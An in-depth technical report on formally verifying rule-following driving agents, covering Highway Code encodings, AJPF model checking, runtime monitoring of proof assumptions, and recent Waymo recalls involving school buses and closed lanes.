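In 2021, Alves and colleagues encoded a version of Rule 170 that told drivers to watch out for pedestrians crossing a road into which the drivers were turning, and to give way to those who had started to cross. According to the Highway Code's *Updates*, the rule changed on 29 January 2022, seven months after the study appeared. It now advises drivers to give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross", and it covers the road the driver is leaving as well as the one being entered. It also advises drivers to stay behind cyclists and motorcyclists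 at junctions.

The core of the old advice was □(*enter* → ¬*crossing*). The new version needs at least:

□((*enter* ∧ *turning*) → ¬(*crossing* ∨ *waiting*))

The 2021 agent has no belief about pedestrians waiting at the kerb. It would turn in front of them and still pass all twelve AJPF checks today, because a change in the law does not invalidate the proofs.

Researchers can miss such changes too. Alves and Schwammberger's paper came out later in 2022 but still uses the old wording. Both also worked on *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022), which quotes the new wording. But its sample test checks only whether a pedestrian is in the road in front of the car, so it would not cover a pedestrian waiting on the pavement.

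Rule 170 is advice, so a proof limited to musts would still hold after this revision. Other changes do affect the musts. On 17 September 2023 the usual limit in built-up areas of Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph, and a car still driving at the old limit would have broken the law on ordinary streets all over the country. An encoding therefore needs to specify where it applies as well as when. In April 2025 the government clarified two parking rules that apply only in Scotland. *Updates* lists amendments on nine dates between 2021 and 2025, although some only improved the wording.

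Overlapping rules make updating riskier. Rules 175 and 176 both deal with stopping at red lights, and in 2020 Alves and colleagues proposed merging them in a digital version. A merged rule needs correcting in only one place, but merging makes the encoding harder to compare with the Code, so RoTRA keeps its duplicates.

### Logical English, language models and timed automata

Sartor and Wyner write the rules in Logical English, which a lawyer with no training in logic can read, and convert them into Prolog. Their version of Rule 171, before they add exceptions, is that a vehicle must stop behind the line if it is at the junction and sees a stop sign and a solid white line. This is clearer than the LTL version, and it keeps the requirement to stop separate from the advice about a safe gap.

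Readable code can still be wrong. Sartor and Wyner's version of Rule 170 includes pedestrians who are waiting, as the current text of the rule does, but it leaves out the condition that the vehicle is turning, so it advises a car going straight on to give way to anyone waiting to cross at the junction. They run their rules on lists of scenarios and in the simulators NetLogo and CARLA, but they don't report how often the answers are right.

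Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how accurately a language model translates rules into Prolog. The model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions. It then describes the scene in plain words, including unstated facts that the rule depends on, such as that a solid line separates opposing lanes. Next, it translates the description into Prolog, and finally it presents the code with a short explanation.

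The team tested this on 20 rules about the solid white line, taken from German court decisions. They compared it with two simpler methods that gave the model 19 worked examples instead of staged instructions. All three used GPT-4.1 and a list of 60 ready-made terms, and people judged the results:

| Method | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| From a loose form of Logical English, with examples | 11 |
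| From ordinary English, with examples | 12 |
| From ordinary English, in four stages | 15 |

The staged method got four rules right that direct translation from English got wrong, and got one wrong that direct translation got right. It looks better, but a difference this small could easily be luck. The first row doesn't measure Sartor and Wyner's system, which uses a fixed converter instead of a language model. GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so repeating the test with a newer model might give higher scores.

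All three methods failed on the same three rules. One bans drivers from starting to overtake when the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. Zin and colleagues found weaknesses that match the sources of error above. The model wrote *safe_distance* without a number, turned "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no end, and didn't consistently rank conflicting rules.

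An accuracy of 75% per rule is far too low for a whole code. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 14 junction rules right would be about 2%. Even at 99% per rule, the chance of getting all 307 rules in the Highway Code right would be only about 5%. Zin and colleagues conclude that experts still have to validate the output.

Alves and Schwammberger take a third approach to building what they call a digital highway code, a machine-readable version of the traffic rules. They draw each rule as a flowchart, then turn it into a timed automaton with conditions about space on its arrows. In the automaton for Rule 170, the car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction", then checks for a gap, and then enters the junction. The check takes between *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the automaton returns to the previous state if the gap has closed.

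This captures order and timing, which Prolog handles badly. But the automaton for Rule 171 requires the car to notice the stop sign and the line and doesn't yet require it to stop, which Alves and Schwammberger leave for later work. A car that creeps forward while looking for a gap would therefore satisfy it. They call their paper a research preview, and it contains no verification results.

### Who could certify an encoding

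Nobody appears to certify encodings of the Highway Code. The Department for Transport is the natural candidate because it publishes the Code. It would need lawyers to decide what each rule means and engineers to confirm that the formula has the same meaning. A manufacturer shouldn't certify its own encoding, because it benefits from lenient readings of terms like "safe gap".

Someone has to decide what the vague terms mean before anybody can certify them. In 2019 the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, discussed a forum on how road rules should apply to automated vehicles. As Alves and colleagues describe it, the forum would interpret terms such as "safe gap" and suggest additions to the Highway Code. In its summary, the Commission also warned against asking developers to prescribe a car's behaviour for every scenario in advance, so the forum could settle common cases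 but not every case.

The certifier should start from the legislation, because the must-directives in the Highway Code only summarise the laws they cite. Someone who encodes a rule from the summary alone may miss a condition. Each formula should be labelled with the sentence it encodes, the law that sentence cites, the date of the text and the countries where it applies.

Agreed test cases would probably find more errors than careful reading. Lawyers would describe short scenes and decide whether the driver broke the rule, and a computer would compare their decisions with the formula's results. A car that rolls past a stop sign on an empty road would have exposed the faulty "until" in the formula for Rule 171. A car that gives way and then enters would have exposed the error in the formula for Rule 172, and a car that never looks would have exposed the one for Rule 170.

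A second team could also encode the same rules without seeing the first version, and a program could then search for situations where the two disagree. The second version could follow the method of Schwammberger and colleagues, who turn each rule into questions about a recorded simulation, such as whether the car was indicating left when it passed a certain point, or whether it stayed behind the cyclist as it approached the turning. A simulation can test many rules at once, so it can show that rules that each passed a separate proof fail when combined. The researchers present this as a plan and give no test results.

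A certificate would still not bind the courts, which decide what the law means. The 20 German rules that Zin and colleagues used all came from judges' interpretations of a single road marking. A later judgment could make a correctly certified encoding wrong without changing the text of the rule.

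## Do the agent's beliefs and actions match the road?

Suppose RoTRA's rules are correct and AJPF has proved that the agent never ignores a must. The car approaches a red light that has the low sun behind it, and the car's camera software doesn't report the light. The car's query to RoTRA therefore leaves out the belief that the light is red. No rule requiring a stop applies, so "stop" isn't on the list RoTRA returns, and the car drives over the line. The proved property still holds, because it only restricts what the agent does when "stop" is on the list.

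The same thing can happen with a perfect camera. Collenette and colleagues describe the rule as requiring a car to stop at the white line if the light is red and the car intends to approach it. In their example query, the car reports *lightRed* as a belief and *approachingTrafficLight* as an intention. The table is based on the assumptions that the rule tests for exactly these two terms and that no other rule would make the car stop.

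| Fault | Reported belief | Reported intention | Is "stop" on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *lightRed* | *approachingTrafficLight* | Yes |
| The camera misses the light | None | *approachingTrafficLight* | No |
| The car doesn't declare its intention | *lightRed* | None | No |
| The car uses a different spelling | *light_red* | *approachingTrafficLight* | No |

In all four cases the agent obeys everything on its list, so AJPF's result is the same.

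Intentions are part of the agent's program, so AJPF could help with the undeclared intention by checking that the agent includes every relevant intention in each query. But an agent that doesn't know there is a light ahead has no intention to approach one, so a missed light may remove both conditions.

Spelling mismatches are easier to catch. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car and RoTRA share a vocabulary, and a short program could enforce this by rejecting any query that contains an unknown word. That check would have caught the mismatch between *visibilityClear* and *visibility_clear* in their fog-light example. The fog-light query uses underscores in every term of more than one word, while the red-light query runs words together as the rule does, so they may have just printed one query in a different style. If the mismatch was real, a duplicate rule, perhaps the one for Rule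 236, still supplied "fog lights off" and hid the problem. A correct reply therefore doesn't show that every relevant rule worked.

### False beliefs and missing beliefs

A false belief can be worse than a missing one. If a car in thick fog reports *visibilityClear* instead of *visibilitySeriouslyReduced*, its list of duties loses the one to use headlights and gains one to switch off its fog lights. Obeying that list makes the car harder to see. Collenette and colleagues accept that sensors may give the car incorrect beliefs, and leave the problem to later experiments.

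Programmers can make missing beliefs less dangerous by choosing what the agent must believe before it acts. An agent that stops only if it believes the light is red will drive on when the camera reports nothing. The toy agent in the first section crosses only if it believes the light is green, so it would wait in that case. AJPF can check that an agent follows this more cautious policy. The agent still has to know that there is a light, perhaps from a map, and the policy doesn't help if the camera mistakes red for green.

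Proving that the camera software is right would be better, but this is difficult when the software is a neural network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues give three reasons. These networks can have millions of parameters, small changes in the surroundings can affect their output, and they usually have no formal specification because they learn from labelled examples. For instance, nobody has a formula for what a red light looks like in an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose an assume-guarantee approach, in which a proof about one part of a system relies on stated assumptions about another, and someone must then check whether those assumptions are true.

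### What the environment model has to include

For the proof to apply to a real car, the environment model must include every sequence of percepts that the car's sensing software could produce. An LTL property that holds on every run of the model then also holds on every run on the road. Including impossible sequences can't make a false property pass, but it can produce counterexamples that would never happen.

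The requirement concerns what the software reports, which may differ from what is on the road. For example, ruling out red and green at the same time requires evidence about the camera software as well as the traffic lights, because the software might report both colors if two sets of lights are in view.

The timing of changes matters as well. The cruise-control agent uses EASS, a variant of Gwendolen in which a separate program, the abstraction engine, turns sensor readings into statements such as *safe*. According to Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, the standard EASS environment model draws new percepts only when the agent performs an action or sleeps. But the agent's plan for accelerating has two steps before its first action:

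1. Delete the belief that the car is braking.
2. Add the belief that the car is accelerating.
3. Perform *accelerate*.

The agent takes one step per reasoning cycle and polls its percepts in every cycle. In the model, nothing changes during the first two steps. On a road, the car in front could brake during those steps, and the agent would stop believing *safe*. But it would already have tested the plan's guard, so it would probably still accelerate and then brake a few cycles later. The cycles may be so short that this hardly matters, but a proof that uses this model doesn't cover the case.

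Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*. Their simulator advances from one event to the next, and they varied how much of the BDI reasoning cycle counted as one event. The world can change between sensing, deliberating and acting if these are separate events, but not if the whole cycle is a single event. They show in a scenario with several drones that the choice of what counts as one event can give misleading results. On real hardware, the operating system decides when each agent runs, which adds variation that a simulator normally controls.

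### The cost of a wide model and the risk of a narrow one

Ferrando and colleagues measured how much time assumptions can save. They first checked a cruise-control agent with every combination of its four percepts. The property was roughly that the car always eventually believes either that the gap is safe or that it is braking. They then added two assumptions: the driver accelerates only when the gap is safe, and the driver has accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit. The first assumption alone removes four of the 16 combinations.

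They also checked an agent that drives a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover between four points on Mars. That agent has eight possible percepts, which give 256 combinations, and its model used nine assumptions.

| Agent | Environment model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Any combination | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control | Two assumptions | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
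| Mars rover | Any combination | Ran out of memory | No result |
| Mars rover | Nine assumptions | 10,438 | 51 s |

For the cruise control, the assumptions reduced both the number of states and the time to about 40% of the original. For the rover, the check was impossible without the assumptions.

However, the second cruise-control assumption is hard to defend. Ferrando and colleagues reason that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit, but they assume that the driver accelerated, and this agent is designed to accelerate to the limit by itself. An ordinary journey on which the driver never touches the pedal would break the assumption, so only the slower proof covers it. The rover has no slower proof, so an equally poor assumption there would leave a real gap.

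A real run that is missing from a narrow model is harder to notice than an impossible run in a wide one, because only the impossible run shows up as a counterexample. Schwammberger and colleagues note that a proof's assumptions have to be validated outside the proof, and they suggest simulating situations at the limits of those assumptions. For example, if a proof assumes that the road has at most two lanes, a tester could simulate a junction where a third lane begins. They add that simulators can be wrong too, so testers have to compare them with physical tests.

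### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The monitors described earlier check whether a car obeys traffic rules. Ferrando and colleagues built a different kind, which checks whether the world still matches the assumptions that AJPF used. The developer writes the assumptions in a small language called EAASL, which has three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When | One belief can hold only while another does | The driver accelerates only while the gap is safe |
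| Before | One belief or action must come earlier than another belief | The rover's wheels are ready before it completes a movement |
| Cause | An action always produces a certain belief | The command to open the rover's mast leads to the belief that the mast is open |

A compiler turns these constraints into a trace expression, a formula that describes the permitted sequences of events. Another program uses the trace expression to generate the environment model for AJPF. When the agent later runs in a vehicle or simulator, a monitor uses the same expression. The monitor receives a message whenever the abstraction engine adds or removes a belief or the agent acts, and it reports any event that the expression doesn't permit.

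To test the idea, the team changed the cruise control so that it no longer overrode the driver. AJPF could not prove the property for this version without assumptions, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe gap prevents the car from ever braking. The proof succeeded when the team assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. The team then ran the agent in a motorway simulator, where they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged a violation as soon as the unsafe acceleration began.

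The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds to process each event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover. Its processing time and memory use didn't grow noticeably over sequences of up to 500 events, so a car could easily run such a monitor.

The monitor would not have helped with the missed red light, because it receives only the beliefs that the sensing software reports. If the camera misses the light, the monitor has no event to check. The car needs a second source of information, such as a map. A developer could assume that the camera reports a light of some colour whenever the map shows a traffic light just ahead, and the monitor would then raise an alarm if the camera reported nothing. But this check would not detect a missed temporary light that was too new to be on the map, or a camera that mistook red for green.

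The monitor can also raise false alarms. Suppose the driver is accelerating with a safe gap and lifts off the pedal just as the gap becomes unsafe. The proof covers this case because the environment model can change both percepts in one step, but the monitor receives the two changes separately. If the message about the gap arrives first, the driver briefly appears to be accelerating with an unsafe gap, and the monitor reports a violation.

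Ferrando and colleagues had not proved that the generated environment model behaves exactly as the trace expression specifies. If the model left out something that the expression permits, a car could, without triggering an alarm, encounter a situation that the proof doesn't cover.

Even a correct alarm is useful only if it triggers a response. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a person or a fail-safe system could take over, but they note that some violations are harmless, and they leave open how to identify the dangerous ones. In the simulated crash, the monitor only wrote an error message. Finding the right assumptions to monitor is also difficult. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) cites the view that deciding what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime verification.

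Monitors are probably most useful during testing, when a violation does little harm. The developers can correct the assumption, generate a new model and run AJPF again before the agent controls a real car.

### From the decision to the brakes

When AJPF records that the agent performed *stop*, the agent has issued the command, but the car may stop late or not at all.

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) and its agent decides to stop when the car is 15 metres from the line. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 11.2 metres. If the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds, the car covers 1.3 metres before braking and stops about 2.4 metres before the line. If they respond after 0.5 seconds, it covers 6.7 metres before braking and stops 2.9 metres beyond the line. AJPF can't distinguish these two cases, because both agents performed *stop* at the right point in their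 programs.

The total delay includes the time the car takes to process the image, complete the necessary reasoning cycles, deliver the command and build up pressure in the brakes. An engineer can measure and add up these times, and the agent must decide early enough to allow for the total. Schwammberger and colleagues plan to add clocks to their formal traffic rules because braking and signalling take time.

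Brakes can also fail. The method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2013 assumes that a separate analysis of the control system has established what each action does. If the environment model makes the car slow down every time the agent brakes, the proof doesn't cover a brake failure. If the model allows failures, AJPF can check how the agent responds to them:

□(A *brake* → ◇(B *slowing* ∨ A *emergency_brake*))

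After braking, the agent must eventually either believe that the car is slowing or use the emergency brake. AJPF has no clock, so a timer outside the agent would have to send a percept such as *brake_timeout* if the car didn't slow down. The proof would also have to assume that either *slowing* or *brake_timeout* always arrives eventually. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the brakes always work, and engineers can test the timer separately.

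Ferrando and colleagues tried a similar failure on the rover by making its mast fail to open in the simulation, which broke the assumption that the command always works. The monitor reported the problem only when the agent performed its next action, turning the wheels. This was soon enough for the rover, but a driving agent might send *brake* and then wait for the car to slow down. With no further action from the agent, the monitor would report nothing while the car kept moving. The trace expressions therefore need a deadline. Ferrando and colleagues mention that a version with timing exists but did not use it here.

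### Lost messages

The agent and the vehicle's other software are usually separate programs that exchange messages. The cruise-control agent communicates with its simulator through network sockets. The rover's agent sends its commands through a bridge to ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of software for robots. A message that goes missing has different effects depending on what it contained:

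- **A new belief**, such as "the light is red". The result is the same as if the camera had missed the light.
- **The removal of a belief**, such as "the light is no longer green". The agent continues to believe that the light is green, and even the cautious agent that waits for green would cross.
- **A command**, such as *stop*. The agent has performed its action, so the property about musts holds, but the car drives on.

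The second case arises because the abstraction engine reports only changes. If it sent the complete set of current beliefs several times a second, the next message would correct the error. The agent could also discard any belief older than, say, half a second. The vehicle's software could acknowledge each command, and the agent could repeat the command if no acknowledgement arrived.

An environment model in which percepts can appear, stay or disappear freely already includes delayed and missing reports, but it doesn't show how often they happen. To include lost commands, the model must also allow an action to have no effect.

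The monitor's position also limits what it can detect. In the design by Ferrando and colleagues, the monitor gets its information from the Java program that links the agent to the vehicle. If a command was lost after leaving that program, the monitor would still record it as an ordinary action. It could detect the loss only through an assumption about the command's effect, as with the rover's mast.

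### Can the interpreter and the checker be trusted?

AJPF's result also depends on a large amount of software that these studies did not prove correct. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their interpreters follow the language definitions. For GOAL, they implemented a variant of the published definition and believed that proving the two equivalent would be manageable.

This gap is less serious if the car uses the same interpreter that was used in the verification. JPF runs the interpreter and the agent's program together, so AJPF checks what the interpreter does with the plans, even where that differs from the language's definition. The difference would matter if a manufacturer switched to another interpreter, or if a reviewer relied on the definition to understand the plans.

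An error in code that the agent and the checker share is more worrying. The AIL uses the same procedure to decide whether a plan's guard is true and whether a belief in a property is true. If a bug made this procedure report that the agent believes *safe* when it doesn't, the agent would accelerate. AJPF would use the same faulty procedure to check that the agent believed *safe*, so the property would pass.

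JPF could also miss states. It identifies states it has already visited by their hashes, short codes calculated from each state's contents. If two different states had the same hash, JPF might skip one of them. This is unlikely in any single check, but a programmer could more easily cause the same problem by setting JPF to ignore a variable that affects the agent's behaviour.

The open-source version of JPF had no LTL checking, so the developers of AJPF wrote their own. Exporting the states to SPIN provides a second check of the formula, but the states still come from JPF.

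### Whether the verified code is the code that runs

Luckcuck and colleagues write that AJPF checks the program code the agent will run in operation. This is true of the agent's plans. Baiardi and colleagues argue that testing should also use the code that will run in operation, because developers have trouble keeping separate simulation and vehicle versions consistent.

But the code around the plans changes. In a car, the agent runs on an ordinary virtual machine instead of JPF, and a Java program connects it to the sensors and controls in place of the environment model. AJPF has not checked this program, so a mistake in it, such as sending *accelerate* to the brake controller, would not affect the proof.

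Software updates can also make a proof's assumptions false. If a manufacturer improved the camera software without changing the agent, running AJPF again would give the same result, even if the new software reported combinations of percepts that the environment model left out. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, criticise the usual separation between evidence from development and evidence from operation, because the resulting safety arguments can't adapt to updates or to changes while the system is running. A manufacturer should at least record which versions of the agent, interpreter, connecting program and sensing software each proof assumes, and review the assumptions whenever any of them changes.

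### What proof assistants offer

Developers could use a proof assistant (a proof-checking program such as Isabelle or Lean) to prove that an interpreter follows the language's definition for every agent program. They could also prove a property for any number of pedestrians at once, and generate working code from the verified definitions, as Rizaldi and colleagues did.

The disadvantage of theorem proving is the work involved. Dennis and colleagues chose model checking in 2011 partly because it is automatic, while theorem proving often took a great deal of effort and usually needed experts. It may take less effort now.

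An agent checker can be moved into a proof assistant in stages. In *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mendez and Brännström (2026) wrote a program that checks sequences of states and actions against rules. They wrote it in Soda, a language that can be partly translated into Lean for formal proof. Their program doesn't check BDI agents, but the developers of an agent checker could take a similar approach and verify its most important parts first, such as the procedure that decides what an agent believes.

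A verified interpreter would still have to run on a real computer and would accept a false percept. Cameras misread scenes far more often than a mature model checker is likely to miss a state, so a manufacturer with a limited budget should probably check the percepts first.

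## Do today's driverless cars contain a program that can be checked this way?

Today's driverless cars probably don't contain a program that can be checked this way, judging by what their developers publish. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all describe systems in which neural networks choose how the car moves, and none mentions a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The companies differ in what they put around the network, and AJPF might be able to check a small program outside it.

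### How Waymo, Tesla and Wayve make decisions

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with three main parts:

- A sensor encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects and their attributes, along with long strings of numbers that only the model uses.
- A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to turn around.
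- A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the trajectories.

This layer is the part of Waymo's system most like a program for obeying rules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks them. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). Shirouzu, reporting for Reuters in July 2026, writes that Waymo still relies partly on rules set out in code and maps. The two accounts are compatible, but neither says how many traffic rules are written as readable code,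 or what happens when the code and the learned parts disagree.

In an October 2025 post reported by Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described one continuously trained network that runs from the sensors to the controls. Correcting a driving mistake in training can change any part of this network, including how it processes the camera image. The design therefore has no fixed point that must contain the statement "the light is red". Elluswamy argues that a network can learn subtle value judgements from examples of real driving.

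Wayve, a London company, also uses a single network. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* attributes this to chief executive Alex Kendall's conviction that one large network would outperform hand-coded modules. Shirouzu reports that the network maps the safe and unsafe space around the car and picks a path through it. Wayve's engineers argue that written rules tend to fail in very unusual situations, because nobody can write rules for events they didn't foresee. Nissan plans to use the system in a van by March 2028, but Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that it is difficult to see how the system makes decisions.

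Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that this argument also helps Waymo commercially, because the company has a long head start in building everything else.

### Why AJPF can't check a neural network

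A neural network is just arithmetic, so somebody could write one in Java and run it on JPF, but the number of possible inputs would make the check hopeless. The toy traffic-light agent has one yes-or-no percept. For a single greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits.

AJPF couldn't check even a much smaller network. A network stores numbers, none of which is labelled *red*, so AJPF couldn't evaluate B(*car*, *red*). According to *Safe-ROS*, rewriting the network as a BDI agent wouldn't help, because such agents are written in terms of beliefs and goals, which are poorly suited to expressing image processing or path planning.

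For a must property to apply to one of these cars, engineers would have to add several things:

- **Percepts.** Some software has to turn sensor data into statements such as *bus_stop_arm_out*. Waymo's encoder already produces objects and attributes. Tesla might need a separate system.
- **Directives.** RoTRA, or something like it, has to list what the car must do.
- **Labels for trajectories.** The network proposes a path with speeds, so a program has to decide whether that path counts as, say, driving past the bus.
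- **An agent with a veto.** It passes each path on or blocks it, and no command may reach the wheels by another route.

The property for a stopped school bus could then take the form used earlier for RoTRA's directives:

□((A *query* ∧ B *must(stay_stopped)*) → (A *query* U A *hold*))

Here *hold* blocks every path that would move the car. The proof doesn't require any assumption about what the network proposes, because the environment model can include both good and bad proposals. It still depends on the percepts and labels being correct. *SanDRA* has a similar design but uses a trajectory check instead of the agent.

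### A verified agent on a nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* tests this idea on a Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled AgileX robot that inspects a mock nuclear waste store. Ordinary ROS navigation software estimates the robot's position from laser scans, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels. Nobody has verified that software, and noise or a wrong position estimate can make it plan an unsafe movement. A Gwendolen agent therefore watches for one hazard, an obstacle within 5 centimetres. If the robot detects one, it must stop immediately.

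The stop signal passes through four steps:

1. A Java program reads the laser scan and gives the agent the percept *too_close* if the nearest reading is below 5 centimetres.
2. The agent's only plan performs *stop_moving* and then adds the belief *stopped*.
3. The Java program sends a stop message to the orchestrator, a small Python program between the navigation software and the wheels.
4. The orchestrator replaces the navigation software's speed commands with zero.

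AJPF covers the second step. It proved that an agent that believes *too_close* eventually believes *stopped*. As with the junction agent, the plan itself adds the belief *stopped*, so completing the plan satisfies the property even if the wheels are still turning. The property also has no deadline, and at half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up the whole 5 centimetres.

For the fourth step, the team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each piece of code must guarantee, and the verifier tries to prove it for every input. The team proved that the orchestrator starts with no stop requested, that it records the latest stop message correctly, and that it sends zero speed while a stop is in force and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. However, these proofs cover a model written in Dafny, and the robot runs the Python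 version.

The Dafny model also differs from the team's description of how the robot starts moving again. The team writes that normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the model a stop remains in force until a message cancels it. The published extract of the Java program only sends stop messages. The full code may well cancel stops, but the three proofs would hold even if the robot never moved again.

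The team then tested the whole system, first in simulation, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep its paths farther from obstacles, and the agent still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. The team doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't estimate a failure rate from these tests.

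The team acknowledges that one fault could disable both the agent and the navigation software, because they share a computer and a laser scanner, although the design allows for separate hardware. The proofs also don't cover sensor errors, late messages or faulty motors. A simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, but the team chose an agent because they want it to do things later that a cut-off can't, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

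Luckcuck and colleagues give the BDI agent a larger role in their architecture for hazardous environments. Their agent makes the executive decisions, so there is no unverified planner for it to overrule. All sensor information passes through the agent and a companion program, the Explainer, which records which plan the agent chose and why. An inspector could ask why a rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and the Explainer would have the agent try out the instruction without moving and report which rule prevented it. Such explanations would help anyone investigating a traffic violation. But in 2022 the architecture was still an unimplemented design, and a car company would have to rebuild its software around it, whereas an overseer like the one in *Safe-ROS* could be added to an existing system.

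### When stopping isn't the safe choice

The Scout Mini is very different from a road vehicle. The best evidence that an AJPF-verified agent has controlled a road vehicle is in the platoon study, where Kamali and colleagues write that the code they checked also controls the real vehicle they were developing. This doesn't show that the agent has driven in public traffic. The cruise-control and junction agents ran in simulations.

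A slow robot can nearly always stop, although *Safe-ROS* warns that stopping beside a hazard may be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a box junction blocks crossing traffic. Waymo's cars have shut down in San Francisco during a power cut, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

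Continuing to drive can be just as wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this behaviour. The fault lay in how the car responded, since it had detected the hazard.

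An overseer for a car therefore needs several responses, such as staying put, slowing down, pulling over or leaving at the next exit. It also needs enough percepts to choose between them, and the extra percepts bring back state explosion. Somebody also has to rank the car's duties for when they conflict.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. The incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

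Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. The software classified some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so they moved off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

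On this account, the cars had noticed the bus, and nothing suggests that the brakes or steering failed. The prediction was wrong, and the decision gave it too much weight. If the decision had been in a Gwendolen agent, the fault might have looked like this:

```
+!move [perform] : {B impeding} <- proceed;
+!move [perform] : {B must(stay_stopped)} <- hold;
+!move [perform] : {True} <- proceed;
```

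An agent that believes it is impeding the bus uses the first plan and never reaches the second, so the must property given earlier fails. In the counterexample, the agent queries its directives, learns that it must stay stopped, believes it is impeding the bus and proceeds. Swapping the first two lines fixes the error.

This is a good case for verifying decisions. The feature for keeping out of the way predated the August release, but the unwanted behaviour appeared only when the predictions changed. Road tests of the earlier software might have missed a wrong priority because the two beliefs seldom occurred together. AJPF would have tried the combination however rare. But Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the priority was in written code or a learned model, and AJPF could have checked it only in a program of the right kind.

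The same proof would not have prevented a Waymo car from passing a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

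For a driving agent, that answer would be a false percept. An agent that accepted it would no longer believe it had to stay stopped, so it could drive on without violating the must property. A more cautious agent might ignore a "No" while its own cameras detected a stop arm, and AJPF could check that policy. But the investigators haven't published what this car's cameras detected, and their findings are preliminary.

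Other causes may still be unknown. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update had worked, and most of the violations in question happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars not recognising the signs, which is a failure of perception. A proof that the agent never ignores mandatory rules would not have revealed this failure, because an agent that has no belief about a closure has no directive to obey.

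The cause of the next incidents is less clear. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A proof about an explicit agent could have caught a wrong priority, which would resemble the school bus fault, but not a failure to recognise the zone. The repair doesn't show which fault was responsible, because Waymo improved the recognition, changed the priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

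It would also be hard to write the property. A flat ban on entering a closed lane would forbid a car to swerve into an empty one to avoid a crash. The obvious exception, again with percepts that change only at a query, is:

□(A *enter_lane* → (¬B *lane_closed* ∨ B *collision_imminent*))

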